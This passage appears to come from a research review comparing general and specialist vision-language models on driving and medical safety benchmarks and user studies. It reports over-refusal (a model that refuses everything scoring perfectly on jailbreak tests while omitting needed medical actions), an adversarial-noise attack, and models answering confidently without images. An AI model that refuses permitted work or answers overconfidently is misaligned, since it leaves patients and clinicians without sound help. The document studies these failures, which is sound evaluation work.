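| DriveLM-Agent | Driving | 3.9 billion | 47% | 60 | 66% | 49% | 0% |
| DriveLM-Challenge | Driving | 7 billion | 35% | 65 | 71% | 44% | 88% |
| EM-VLM4AD | Driving | 0.7 billion | 33% | 54 | 53% | 35% | 0% |

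Privacy results depended heavily on the question and prompt. GPT-4o-mini almost always refused to profile pedestrians but refused only 0.3% of questions about vehicle details such as number plates. LLaVA-v1.6 refused 4% of questions about location, but 100% when the prompt included one example of a refusal.

The specialists' apparent lead on uncertainty is partly a quirk of the measure. A model that expresses uncertainty about every answer gets credit for each wrong one, so its uncertainty accuracy is 100% minus its ordinary accuracy. EM-VLM4AD did this on one dataset, where it answered 20% of questions correctly and scored 80% for uncertainty. Hua and colleagues write that GPT-4o-mini was the most overconfident model, at about 45%, but their table lists LLaVA-v1.6 at that figure and GPT-4o-mini at 28%.

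Specialists also resisted one kind of attack better. Misleading noise designed using a model's own internals cut LLaVA-v1.6's accuracy to between 0% and 2.4%, while EM-VLM4AD's stayed between 13% and 48%. The attack barely changed EM-VLM4AD's results on three of the five datasets, possibly because its answers there hardly depended on the picture. That kind of robustness would be undesirable in a car.

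### Why the general models might have won

Hua and colleagues suggest that the general models benefit from larger size and better language skills. Size alone doesn't explain the gap, since Dolphins is larger than LLaVA-v1.6. The quality of the specialists probably matters more. They are built on older models, and three of them were trained on the same driving dataset. Hua and colleagues trained two of these, for about 40 and 8 hours on a single graphics card. Commercial driving models get far more training, so the result is weak evidence about them.

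Using GPT-4o as the grader widened the gap between the general models and the driving specialists but did not create it. GPT-4o marked open answers for helpfulness and detail as well as accuracy, which favours fluent chatbots. Dolphins trailed LLaVA-v1.6 by 19 points on open answers and by 3 points on fixed ones, which no AI judged. GPT-4o also wrote some of the questions. But the general models still outscored the specialists on questions from DriveLM-NuScenes, an existing dataset, even though three of the specialists had learned from its training set.

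The overall scores are relative to the best model. Where higher is better, Hua and colleagues divide each result by the best one, which cannot change the order on a single measure. Where lower is better, they use

relative score = (2 × best − result) / best × 100%

This formula gives extreme scores when the best result is close to zero. DriveLM-Challenge had an average overconfidence rate of 1.24%, so GPT-4o-mini's 27.98% would convert to about −2,056%. The overall scores are therefore hard to interpret, but the raw results show that the general models were more accurate.

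The remaining explanation is that training on driving data damaged abilities the models already had. Hua and colleagues suspect this happened with languages, because DriveLM-Agent's accuracy was 68% in English but 23% in Hindi. However, they did not test the models that the specialists were built from, so the weakness may have existed before the driving training.

### Matched comparisons in medicine

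Testing that explanation requires pairs of models that differ mainly in specialist training. Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*, compared general and medical models from the same families, such as Gemma and MedGemma, on 12 datasets. They estimated the difference with a model of the form

score = baseline + β × general + dataset + family + individual model + error

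where "general" is 1 for a general model and 0 for a medical one. A positive β favours the general models. The other terms allow for some datasets being harder and some families being stronger. The table gives β in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | Image questions | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Both as released | −7 (−12 to −1) | −4 (−11 to 3) |
| General model after light training on the task, medical model as released | +9 (3 to 14) | +18 (5 to 31) |
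| Both after light training, on unfamiliar types of image | +6 (0 to 11) | +5 (−1 to 11) |

Without further training, the medical models answered questions more accurately than the general models, which is evidence against the idea that specialisation generally makes a model less accurate. This advantage disappeared once the general models had some training on the task, but the medical models had none in that comparison. When both had the same training on the task, the general models did slightly better on unfamiliar images, so specialisation may make a model less adaptable.

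Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Have Medical Vision-Language Models Come?*, tested models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and found that large general models matched or beat medical ones on several benchmarks. Both studies measured accuracy, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test calibration or fairness across patient groups. The studies therefore leave open whether medical training weakens refusals or privacy protection. The CARES results are consistent with weaker privacy protection, but its general and medical models are not matched pairs. *CLINIC* (2025) extends trustworthiness testing to healthcare language models in several languages.

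### Newer driving suites and models

*Is Your VLM for Autonomous Driving Safety-Ready?* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also known as *DSBench*, tests whether models notice hazards on the road and inside the car, such as a distracted driver. The two existing models specialized for driving scored 34 and 30 out of 100, behind GPT-4o with 43 and ByteDance's Seed-1.6 with 50. The gap was smaller against general models of similar size (7 or 8 billion parameters), which scored between 33 and 44.

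Meng and colleagues then trained one of these general models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on their own driving-safety data. Its score rose from 33 to 68, the highest in the study, so specialist training can help a great deal when it covers the hazards in the test. But some of the gain may come from familiarity with the question style, because the benchmark and the training data belong to the same collection.

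Results for models from 2026 are mixed. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) compared three general models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-E4B, with two driving models on four sets of questions. All three general models beat both driving models on three of the sets, though one of those had only 50 questions. On the fourth, which involves identifying and counting objects around the car, NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo-1.5 came first with 50%. It came last on questions from French driving-theory tests, with 45.5%. Alpamayo is mainly meant to plan a path, so a weak result on theory questions does not show that it drives badly.

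Artificial glare affected the driving models less than the general ones. On the object questions, it cut the general models' accuracy by 7 to 13 points and Alpamayo's by 5, while DriveFusionQA, the other driving model, gained a point. But DriveFusionQA's confidence became a poorer guide to whether its answers were right, and Mammen and colleagues do not take its gain as a sign that it used the image better. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) found that six open models with competitive accuracy relied heavily on the wording of questions and made confident decisions even without an image.

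A single accuracy score is therefore a poor guide to the other dimensions, even within driving. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) also found, in *GWMDriveVLA*, that accuracy on clean images did not predict robustness to degraded ones across ten families of models that plan a vehicle's path. Among the 15 general and specialist models in *DriveHierarchy* (2026), the strongest model changes from task to task.

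### The same models in two suites

Very few models allow a direct comparison between a general suite and a sector suite. One source of overlap is SCD-Bench, a set of 5,043 driving questions from *Evaluation of Safety Cognition Capability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2025). It tests 12 general models on misleading, ambiguous and dangerous instructions, and its main score is the share of safe replies.

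Two open models have overall scores on both MultiTrust-X and SCD-Bench. Phi-3.5-Vision scored 66.3 on MultiTrust-X and 22.9 on SCD-Bench, while GLM-4V-9B scored 63.9 and 17.5. Both benchmarks rank the models in the same order, but with only two models, that would happen by chance half the time.

A high score for refusing bad instructions does not guarantee that a model will check what it is told against the scene. Phi-3.5-Vision was the best open model on MultiTrust-X before Zhang and colleagues trained their own. On SCD-Bench, it safely rejected 92% of instructions that openly broke traffic law, but fewer than 1% of false statements about an object in the scene, such as a police officer who was not there. GLM-4V-9B rejected 96% and 0.5%. InternVL2-8B rejected over 90% of both, so a model can have both skills.

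LLaVA-v1.6 is the only model that appears in both CARES and AutoTrust. It ranked fourth of six on accuracy in CARES, behind two medical specialists, and second of six in AutoTrust, ahead of every driving specialist. Its rank depended on how strong the specialists were as well as on its own ability, so a hospital or carmaker would learn more from testing LLaVA-v1.6 against the specific models it could buy.

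## Do general scores track safety in clinical tests?

Language models with higher scores on general benchmarks tend to give safer medical advice, but the scores explain less than half of the differences in safety. The main evidence comes from NOHARM, a test of medical work. NOHARM uses only text cases and compares its results with benchmarks of ability and user preference, not with a general safety suite. For medical images, most of the evidence is about the narrower question of whether a model with a high score used the image at all.

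### How NOHARM scores harm

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested 31 language models on 100 cases that primary care doctors had sent to specialists for advice. The cases cover 10 specialties and reflect the gaps and uncertainty of real messages better than exam questions do. The team altered details such as exact ages and test results to protect patients' identities.

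For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or arranging follow-up. Three doctors rated each of the 4,249 actions across all cases from 1 to 9, for a total of 12,747 ratings. A rating of 7 or more means the doctor should recommend the action, 3 or less means they should not, and anything between is uncertain. An error is more severe the further the action's rating is from the midpoint. Leaving out an action rated 9 is a severe harm of omission, and recommending one rated 1 is a severe harm of commission.

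One case concerns a woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to a nivolumab infusion and wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 recommended holding the next dose and consulting her oncologist and an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended giving it more slowly, after drugs to prevent a reaction. The researchers present Gemini's answer as the weaker one, although the model had the highest safety score of the 31 models in 2025.

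Models answer in free text, and a second AI system matches each answer to the list of options. In a 2026 revision of the study, Wu and colleagues checked this grader against doctors using kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.80 between the grader and the doctors, and 0.78 among the doctors themselves. AI judges do much worse without such a list. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which different models, asked for absolute scores, agreed at only 0.04 on a similar measure.

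### Severe errors are mostly omissions

The best model made at least one severe error in about 9% of cases, and the worst did so in 22%. Always recommending reassurance and nothing else would have led to at least one in about 29% of cases. The weakest models made more severe errors in total than this baseline, about 40 compared with 29, but their errors were concentrated in fewer cases.

Doctors would not necessarily do better than the models. On a subset of 30 cases, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher on safety than ten internal medicine doctors working without AI. The models have also changed since 2025, but they still make severe errors. *No-Harm-Jury* reports a worst rate of 24.6% in the revised study, which covered 20 language models and four clinical tools.

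Omissions made up 76.6% of severe errors and 50.2% of all harmful errors. The grader probably inflates both figures, because it often counts an action as missing when the answer only implies it. Many omissions also concern counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. But an answer that omits a needed test can delay a diagnosis, and a busy reader may not notice the omission.

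General safety suites mostly test whether a model says something it should not. A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on MultiTrust-X's jailbreaking tasks. In NOHARM, the equivalent behaviour causes severe harm in more than a quarter of cases. Making a model more cautious could therefore raise its score on a general suite while making its medical advice more dangerous.

### What a correlation of 0.64 means

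Wu and colleagues scored each model on three measures and compared the scores with results from five outside benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and MedQA consists of medical licensing questions. LMArena ranks chatbots by having people vote for the better of two answers. ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam are hard tests of general reasoning and knowledge.

| NOHARM measure | What it rewards | Lowest and highest model | Benchmarks with a significant correlation |
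|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Avoiding harm, with severe harm counting most | o1 mini 46%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 70% | LMArena (r = 0.64), GPQA-Diamond (r = 0.61) |
| Completeness | Recommending every action whose omission would cause at least moderate harm | o3 mini 28%, LiSA 1.0 67% | None |
| Restraint | Avoiding actions of uncertain value | Llama 4 Scout 45%, o3 mini 69% | MedQA (r = 0.51) |

Here r is the Pearson correlation, which uses scores instead of ranks. Its square is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relation with the other explains. For LMArena, 0.64² is 0.41, which leaves 59% of the variation in Safety unexplained. GPQA-Diamond leaves 63% unexplained.

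With so few models, the correlation is itself uncertain. The usual way to calculate a margin of error is to convert r to a quantity whose error is easier to work out:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = 0.758, with standard error 1/√(n − 3) = 0.189 for n = 31

The 95% interval for r is 0.37 to 0.81, calculated by going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back. The general score could therefore account for between 14% and 66% of the variation in Safety. Some of the 31 systems are clinical search tools that may have no LMArena score, but the interval would be almost the same with 29 models (0.36 to 0.82).

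A correlation of this size is useful for ruling out weak models. If it is exactly 0.64 and both scores follow a bell curve, a model in the bottom quarter on LMArena has only about a one-in-six chance of being safer than the median model. A hospital with dozens of candidates could reasonably start by dropping the ones with poor general scores. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* similarly presents its exam results as a way to screen models, not as a substitute for clinical validation.

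The same score is much less useful for choosing among the models that remain because of range restriction, a problem most buyers face. Under the same assumptions, the correlation within the top quarter falls to about 0.38, which leaves 86% of the variation in Safety unexplained.

Scores on MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, were correlated with Restraint but not with Safety or Completeness. More restrained models tended to be less complete, with a correlation of −0.69 across 177 single models and combinations of models. o3 mini had the highest Restraint and the lowest Completeness. A hospital that chose a model by its exam results might therefore get one that rarely suggests doubtful tests but often leaves out necessary ones.

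A weak correlation with Completeness may exist even though Wu and colleagues did not detect one. A study of 31 models would usually fail to detect a true correlation of 0.3, and the stricter threshold needed for testing 15 pairs of measures makes detection even less likely. Unlike Gevers and Daelemans, Wu and colleagues also did not control for general ability, so the correlations they did find may reflect little else.

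### Rankings change with the test

Comparisons between general chatbots and specialised clinical tools show how much a ranking can depend on the benchmark. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which the general models outscored the clinical tools on three medical benchmarks. Gemini scored 97.4% on licensing questions, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence, a search assistant for doctors. The gap was wider on realistic health conversations, where GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence scored 62.6%.

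In the revised NOHARM study, clinical tools that search medical sources did better than general models. Fortune (2026) reported that Doximity Ask, another assistant for doctors, ranked first in a comparison that included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The two studies used different model versions and partly different tools, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but a buyer who read only one would misjudge how settled the question is.

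OpenEvidence disputes the result. Its chief executive told Fortune that a rigorous study would not let companies ask for retests, and that the work had not been peer reviewed. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that one company asked for a repeat because it was updating its system during the test, and they report both results. The benchmark has 100 cases, each in an original version and ten variants with details that should not affect the advice. Fortune describes these as 1,100 real cases, but they provide much less independent evidence than 1,100 separate cases would.

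Absolute scores transfer even less well than rankings. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reports on BRIDGE, a benchmark built from health records, case reports and consultations. Top models score about 92 on medical exams, but the best score on BRIDGE was 44.8%. The tasks differ in difficulty and marking, so loss of skill does not explain the whole gap. Stanford Medicine (2026) describes a better-controlled comparison, in which researchers altered exam questions without changing the reasoning they required. Accuracy fell sharply across leading systems, in some cases by more than a third.

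### Accuracy and dangerous errors in radiology

Even a medical accuracy score may be a poor guide to safety if some wrong answers are much more dangerous than others. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), using RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 multiple-choice radiology questions that describe findings in words, without images. A radiologist labelled each wrong option by whether acting on it could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. Choosing an option that could is a "high-risk error".

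The researchers ran 34 openly available models, with 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, under six conditions. The models answered from memory, with a clinician's note supporting the correct answer, with the same note plus a distracting sentence, with material from one of two search systems, or with as much retrieved text as fit in their context windows. "Dangerous overconfidence" means a high-risk or unsafe error that the model made consistently when asked the same question repeatedly.

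| Condition | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence | High-risk share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 45% |
| Clinician's note | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 44% |
| Note with a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 47% |
| Simple search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 40% |
| Multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 47% |
| Maximum retrieved text | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% | 41% |

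In Wind and colleagues' averages, high-risk errors fell roughly in line with errors in general. Between 40% and 47% of wrong answers were high-risk in every condition (last column, calculated from the published figures). Ranking the six conditions by accuracy and by high-risk errors gives almost the same order, except that the two search systems swap places. These averages support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that safety did not track accuracy.

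Moving from simple to multi-step search raised accuracy by about two points, but it also slightly increased high-risk errors and raised dangerous overconfidence from 5.7% to 8.0%. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would have picked the more dangerous system. The models' confidence would not have helped the hospital catch the errors either. When answering from memory, the models averaged 95% confidence on correct answers and 88% on high-risk errors.

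The results are stronger evidence that a model's safety depends on the information it receives. The test condition accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, and the model's family for 8%. These figures exaggerate the contrast, because most of the difference between conditions came from notes written by someone who already knew the answer, which a hospital cannot supply. Another 40% or so of the variation is explained by neither category, and it includes differences between small and large models in the same family. Still, a general benchmark score measures only the model, while the error rate in a hospital also depends on the model's search tools, instructions and records.

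NOHARM, a 2025 study, also suggests that a general score for one model is a weak guide to the safety of a team that includes it. The top five three-model teams, whose members reviewed one another's advice, scored 8 points higher on Safety than the top five single models. The best team combined Llama 4 Scout, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the clinical search tool LiSA.

The high-risk errors in RadSaFE-200 were also concentrated in a few questions. On each of the worst 15, between 53% and 97% of models made a high-risk error when answering from memory. Those questions are 7.5% of the test but account for at least a third of its high-risk errors. Knowing which questions most models get wrong may therefore be more useful for predicting the kind of failure than knowing any one model's average.

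### Passing image tests without the image

Another problem with medical image benchmarks is that a model can sometimes answer correctly without seeing the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from two question sets drawn from the medical journals *JAMA* and *NEJM*. GPT-5's accuracy on the 1,141 JAMA questions fell only from 87% to 83%, so most of these questions barely tested vision. The drop was larger on the 743 NEJM questions.

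The researchers then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Guessing would score 20%. The table also includes the models' scores for writing chest X-ray reports, where higher is better. These scores come from RadCliQ, an automatic measure designed to approximate the errors a radiologist would find.

| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | Image-dependent questions, with image | Image-dependent questions, without | X-ray report score |
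|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81% | 68% | 66% | 38% | 0.628 |
| OpenAI o3 | 81% | 67% | 62% | 38% | 0.596 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 65% | 67% | 37% | 0.648 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 76% | 66% | 59% | 34% | 0.626 |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 37% | 46% | 3% | 0.670 |

GPT-4o had the lowest benchmark scores of the five models but behaved most safely when the image was missing, because it usually declined to answer. The other four guessed and scored well above chance. Gu and colleagues attribute those scores to clues in the answer options and to memorised questions, since many of the items are public. But their prompts told the models to reply only with an option, which encourages guessing, and a clinician who forgot to attach a scan would probably word the request differently.

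*MIRAGE* (2026) asks open-ended questions, such as what type of fracture is visible in an X-ray, without providing an image or a list of options. It counts how often a model answers without mentioning that the image is missing or expressing uncertainty.

Writing X-ray reports is closer to clinical work than answering exam questions, and the models' report scores do not follow their exam results. GPT-4o ranked first of the five models on reports and last on the NEJM questions. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about −0.6, but adding a DeepSeek model that did badly on both brings it to about 0.1. With so few models, neither correlation is strong evidence, and the automatic report score may partly reward writing in the style of the original reports. MedVERSA, a specialist medical model, scored 1.103 on reports, far ahead of all the general models.

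Some of the paper's other tests are less alarming than its abstract, which states that leading systems "flip answers under trivial prompt changes." Shuffling the answer options lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 38% to 32% when it had no image. With the image, its accuracy rose from 66% to 71%, and no model lost more than about 3 points. Gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out in average accuracy, but the averages here show no sign of a serious problem.

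In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in 40 questions with one that made a different option correct, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. They interpret the drop as brittle reliance on familiar pairs of images and answers. But 52% is far above chance, so the model followed the new image about half the time, and the researchers acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read. In June, the cardiologist Topol (2026) announced a study in *Nature Medicine*, possibly a later version of this one, that found faulty reasoning, shortcuts and hallucinations in models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

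### Consistent answers that ignore the scan

General benchmarks usually treat stable answers as a sign of robustness. For a model that reads scans, stability is good only if the answer also depends on the scan.

In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) measured how often models change their answers when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. They wrote 92,856 rewordings of 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, for example replacing "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung". Depending on the model and dataset, between 3% and 37% of rewordings reversed the model's yes-or-no answer. Small changes of framing, such as asking whether there is "any sign of" a condition, caused the most reversals, while synonyms caused relatively few.

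The researchers then replaced the X-rays with blank grey images. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, gave the same answer 85% of the time, and the smaller MedGemma-4B did so 66% of the time. The larger model was also more consistent on these questions, which suggests that some of its consistency came from the wording. But the smaller model was more consistent on the wider set of questions from the same hospital, so the comparison depends on which questions the researchers include.

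An accuracy benchmark could fail to show an improvement in consistency. Sadanandan and Behzadan found a feature inside MedGemma-4B that responded to how a question was framed. Suppressing it reduced reversals in the model's answers by 31% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, so a buyer comparing only accuracy scores would have preferred the less consistent version.

In *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026), the same researchers combined the two tests. They label an answer "Dangerous" if it stays the same under every rewording and when the image is absent. The table shows results for three versions of MedGemma-4B on 98 questions with about equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. The researchers had retrained two of them to answer more consistently.

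| Version | Answers that changed with wording | "Dangerous" answers | "Dangerous" share of consistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 43% | 26% | 45% |
| Five layers retrained | 20% | 58% | 73% |
| All layers retrained | 4% | 79% | 82% |

Across five models and two datasets, the share of answers that changed with wording correlated at −0.89 with the share of "Dangerous" answers. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since an answer that changes with wording cannot count as "Dangerous". Looking only at consistent answers removes that effect and weakens the correlation to about −0.57, based on ten results that are not independent. The pattern is still clear within MedGemma, as the last column shows.

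The "Dangerous" label also covers too many answers. Suppose a model reads every X-ray perfectly but answers "yes" whenever it has no image. On a balanced set of questions, half of its answers would stay the same without the image, and all of those would count as "Dangerous". On the second dataset, where 81% of the correct answers are "yes", the share would be 81%. The paper acknowledges that its test gives an upper bound on reliance on text.

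Even so, some results are too high to explain this way. On the second dataset, 98.5% of the answers from LLaVA-Rad, a model specialised in radiology, were "Dangerous". Its accuracy was 83%, but answering "yes" to every question would have scored 81%. Its answers changed with wording only 1.5% of the time, so a hospital that checked only accuracy and consistency would have found little wrong with it. Checking confidence would not have exposed the problem either, because across models these answers were more confident than the ones that used the image but changed with wording. Running each question once more without the image would have revealed the problem with little extra work.

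### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares models' scores on a general multimodal safety suite with a measure of clinical harm. CARES applies similar categories to medical images but does not rate how much harm a wrong answer would do. MedGuard, a text benchmark that Wind and colleagues describe, tests medical models for truthfulness, resilience, fairness, robustness and privacy. Its creators found that models did poorly on these even when their accuracy was close to doctors'. This is a reason to test safety separately from accuracy, but it is not evidence that the scores predict harm.

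Two known correlations give only a rough, indirect estimate of how well MultiTrust-X scores track clinical safety. The scores had a correlation of 0.69 with general ability, and general ability, as measured by LMArena, had a correlation of 0.64 with Safety in NOHARM. If general ability were the only link, the correlation between MultiTrust-X scores and clinical safety would be 0.69 × 0.64, or about 0.44, and the scores would explain about a fifth of the variation in clinical safety.

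But the suite also measures refusals and privacy, which could have their own relation to clinical safety, for better or worse. Even if all the figures came from the same models, two correlations of 0.69 and 0.64 would be compatible with any value from −0.11 to nearly 1 for the third:

0.69 × 0.64 ± √((1 − 0.69²)(1 − 0.64²)) = 0.44 ± 0.56

The figures in fact come from different models and different measures of ability, so the true range of possibilities is wider still.

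Researchers could answer this question by running the same current VLMs on a general safety suite and on image-based clinical cases with harm ratings like NOHARM's. They would need about 38 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.44, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. They would need even more to separate the effect of safety scores from that of general ability.

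## Do clinical test results hold when people use the system?

Clinical test results often do not hold when people use the system. In one randomised study, language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of medical cases, but people using the same models did so in about 34%. Trials of imaging AI have had mixed results. This evidence is about whether results on clinical tests carry over to use by people. It comes from text-only chatbots and specialised imaging software, so none of it directly tests a general multimodal benchmark.

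### Members of the public with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios. In one scenario, a student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had compiled the relevant conditions.

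The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a web search. The last group did better than the chatbot users at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high, and about equally well at choosing an action. The models alone chose the right action 56% of the time, but their users did so less than 45% of the time.

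| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with users | Relevant conditions per user's final answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 99% | 67% | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 66% | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Command R+ | 91% | 73% | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| No assigned model | – | – | 0.55 to 0.67 |

Command R+ did worst when tested without users. In conversation it mentioned a relevant condition most often, yet its users named relevant conditions least often. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, and three models are too few to establish a pattern. Still, a buyer who knew only how the models did without users would have learned little about which one helped people most.

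Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room while the other got correct advice to seek emergency care.

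Users also had trouble picking out the relevant conditions from the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions users finally listed, 39% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked at random from those suggestions.

Neither of two cheaper tests predicted these results. Bean and colleagues picked 236 questions about the same conditions from the exam benchmark MedQA. In several scenarios, a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer. The researchers also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people, and their scores did not track which scenarios people found hard. A regression of human scores on simulated ones would have a slope near 1 if the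 two matched, but the slopes for naming conditions were between −0.17 and −0.01. The margins of error are wide because there were only ten scenarios per model.

The participants were not ill, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, but higher exam scores would not be evidence that they do.

### Where the 61 points went

Raman and colleagues used this study's data to estimate how much each difference between the test and real use contributed to the drop. They started with the original test and made it more realistic one step at a time.

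| What the measurement includes | Relevant condition named | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A full description by doctors, in one prompt | 95% | |
| A patient's own description, in one prompt | 83% | 12 points |
| A patient's own description, in a conversation | 64% | 19 points |
| The patient's final answer after the conversation | 34% | 30 points |

The 64% is slightly lower than the 66% to 73% that Bean and colleagues report for the same stage. With their average of about 69% instead, the first two steps would account for 26 percentage points and the last step for 35.

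Raman and colleagues write the whole gap as a sum of contributions, one for each assumption a that the benchmark makes about its use:

R_D(f) − R_B(f) ≈ Σ Γₐ

The paper describes this as a rough guide because each step's contribution depends on the order of the steps, as its own figures can illustrate. Users named a relevant condition about 53% as often as the models mentioned one in conversation (34% versus 64%). If users had instead read the model's reply to a doctor's full description and kept correct suggestions at the same rate, accuracy would have fallen from 95% to about 50% at that step. Users' decisions would then account for 45 points, and wording and conversation together for only 16. The paper's estimate of 31 points for wording and conversation, whichever of the two comes first, assumes that the user's decision always comes last.

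Raman and colleagues call the assumptions behind the first two steps task assumptions. These concern the conversation, such as who writes the question and whether there is more than one exchange. Researchers can check them by collecting real conversations and testing whether their prompts and replies have the same distribution as the benchmark's (P_B = P_D). If the distributions differ, a designer can rewrite the benchmark.

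Outcome assumptions concern what happens after the conversation, such as whether the patient acts on the advice. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly diagnoses appendicitis and a patient who dismisses the advice. The benchmark counts this as a success, but the patient is no better off than with a wrong answer. Better questions cannot fix this, because prompts and replies contain no record of what the patient did.

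Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of assumption overlap. Some of the last 30 points probably reflect how the models answered, since a person given several suggestions, most of them wrong, has to guess. A benchmark could penalise such lists, but only a study with real people could show that shorter lists lead to better decisions.

### Health workers with a second opinion

Professionals might filter a model's advice better than the public does. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this during 660 patient visits at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker saw each patient, drafted a care plan and revised it after receiving comments from a language model. A clinic doctor then examined and treated the same patient, and rated the draft and revised plans without knowing which was which. Patients received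 only the doctor's treatment.

After seeing the model's advice, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they reported in 95% of visits that the model helped them provide better care. But the doctors found an error in 64% of the original plans and in only about one percentage point fewer of the revised plans, a difference that could be due to chance. The revised plans left out needed drugs slightly less often but included more useless tests.

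Laboratory results were similar. The revisions added 27 anaemia tests, and one was positive, whereas about 11% of the patients screened for anaemia had an abnormal result. For malaria, the revisions removed 30 tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In that case, the model had advised confirming the infection before treatment, which a benchmark would have marked as correct, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

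Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare the model's suggestions with the doctors' plans. About 53% of the suggestions would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the doctor's. The health workers followed a third of all suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plans closer. They were therefore only slightly more likely to follow a helpful suggestion than an unhelpful one.

Three academic doctors also reviewed written notes for 59 patients, chosen mostly because the clinic doctors' ratings were high or had changed a lot. The academics judged that the model's advice cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. For the same patients, the clinic doctors' ratings showed a fall of 4 points, which again could be due to chance. The two groups disagreed mainly about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and the academics may have been right about the long-term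 benefit of treating it. But the disagreement is a reason for caution about any test, including NOHARM, in which doctors judge care from written cases.

The Nigerian study measured a gap between favourable opinions of the advice and the advice's effect on care. Raman and colleagues cite it as an example of a gap between benchmark and deployment, but the study had no benchmark.

### When radiologists see the AI's answer

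Imaging software usually advises a radiologist, who can accept or reject its finding. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, the accuracy of the pair is

team accuracy = p × (reader's accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (reader's accuracy when the AI is wrong)

A test of the software alone estimates p. The other two quantities depend on the clinician reading the images, and researchers measure them in reader studies, in which clinicians interpret the same kind of images with and without AI.

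*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that readers of X-rays became 13.4 points more accurate after seeing correct AI feedback and 4.8 points less accurate after incorrect feedback (9.6 points less for students). If readers always responded this way, the feedback would raise average accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 26% of the time, or 42% for students. But the average would not show which patients had a reader who abandoned the right answer.

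Automation bias means accepting automated advice despite evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a much larger effect in a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggested category was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The suggestions did not come from a real AI product. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten correct, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used commercial software, but half of its 20 cases contained at least one false alarm. Such studies can measure how people respond to errors, but the effect may differ in size in a hospital where errors are rarer.

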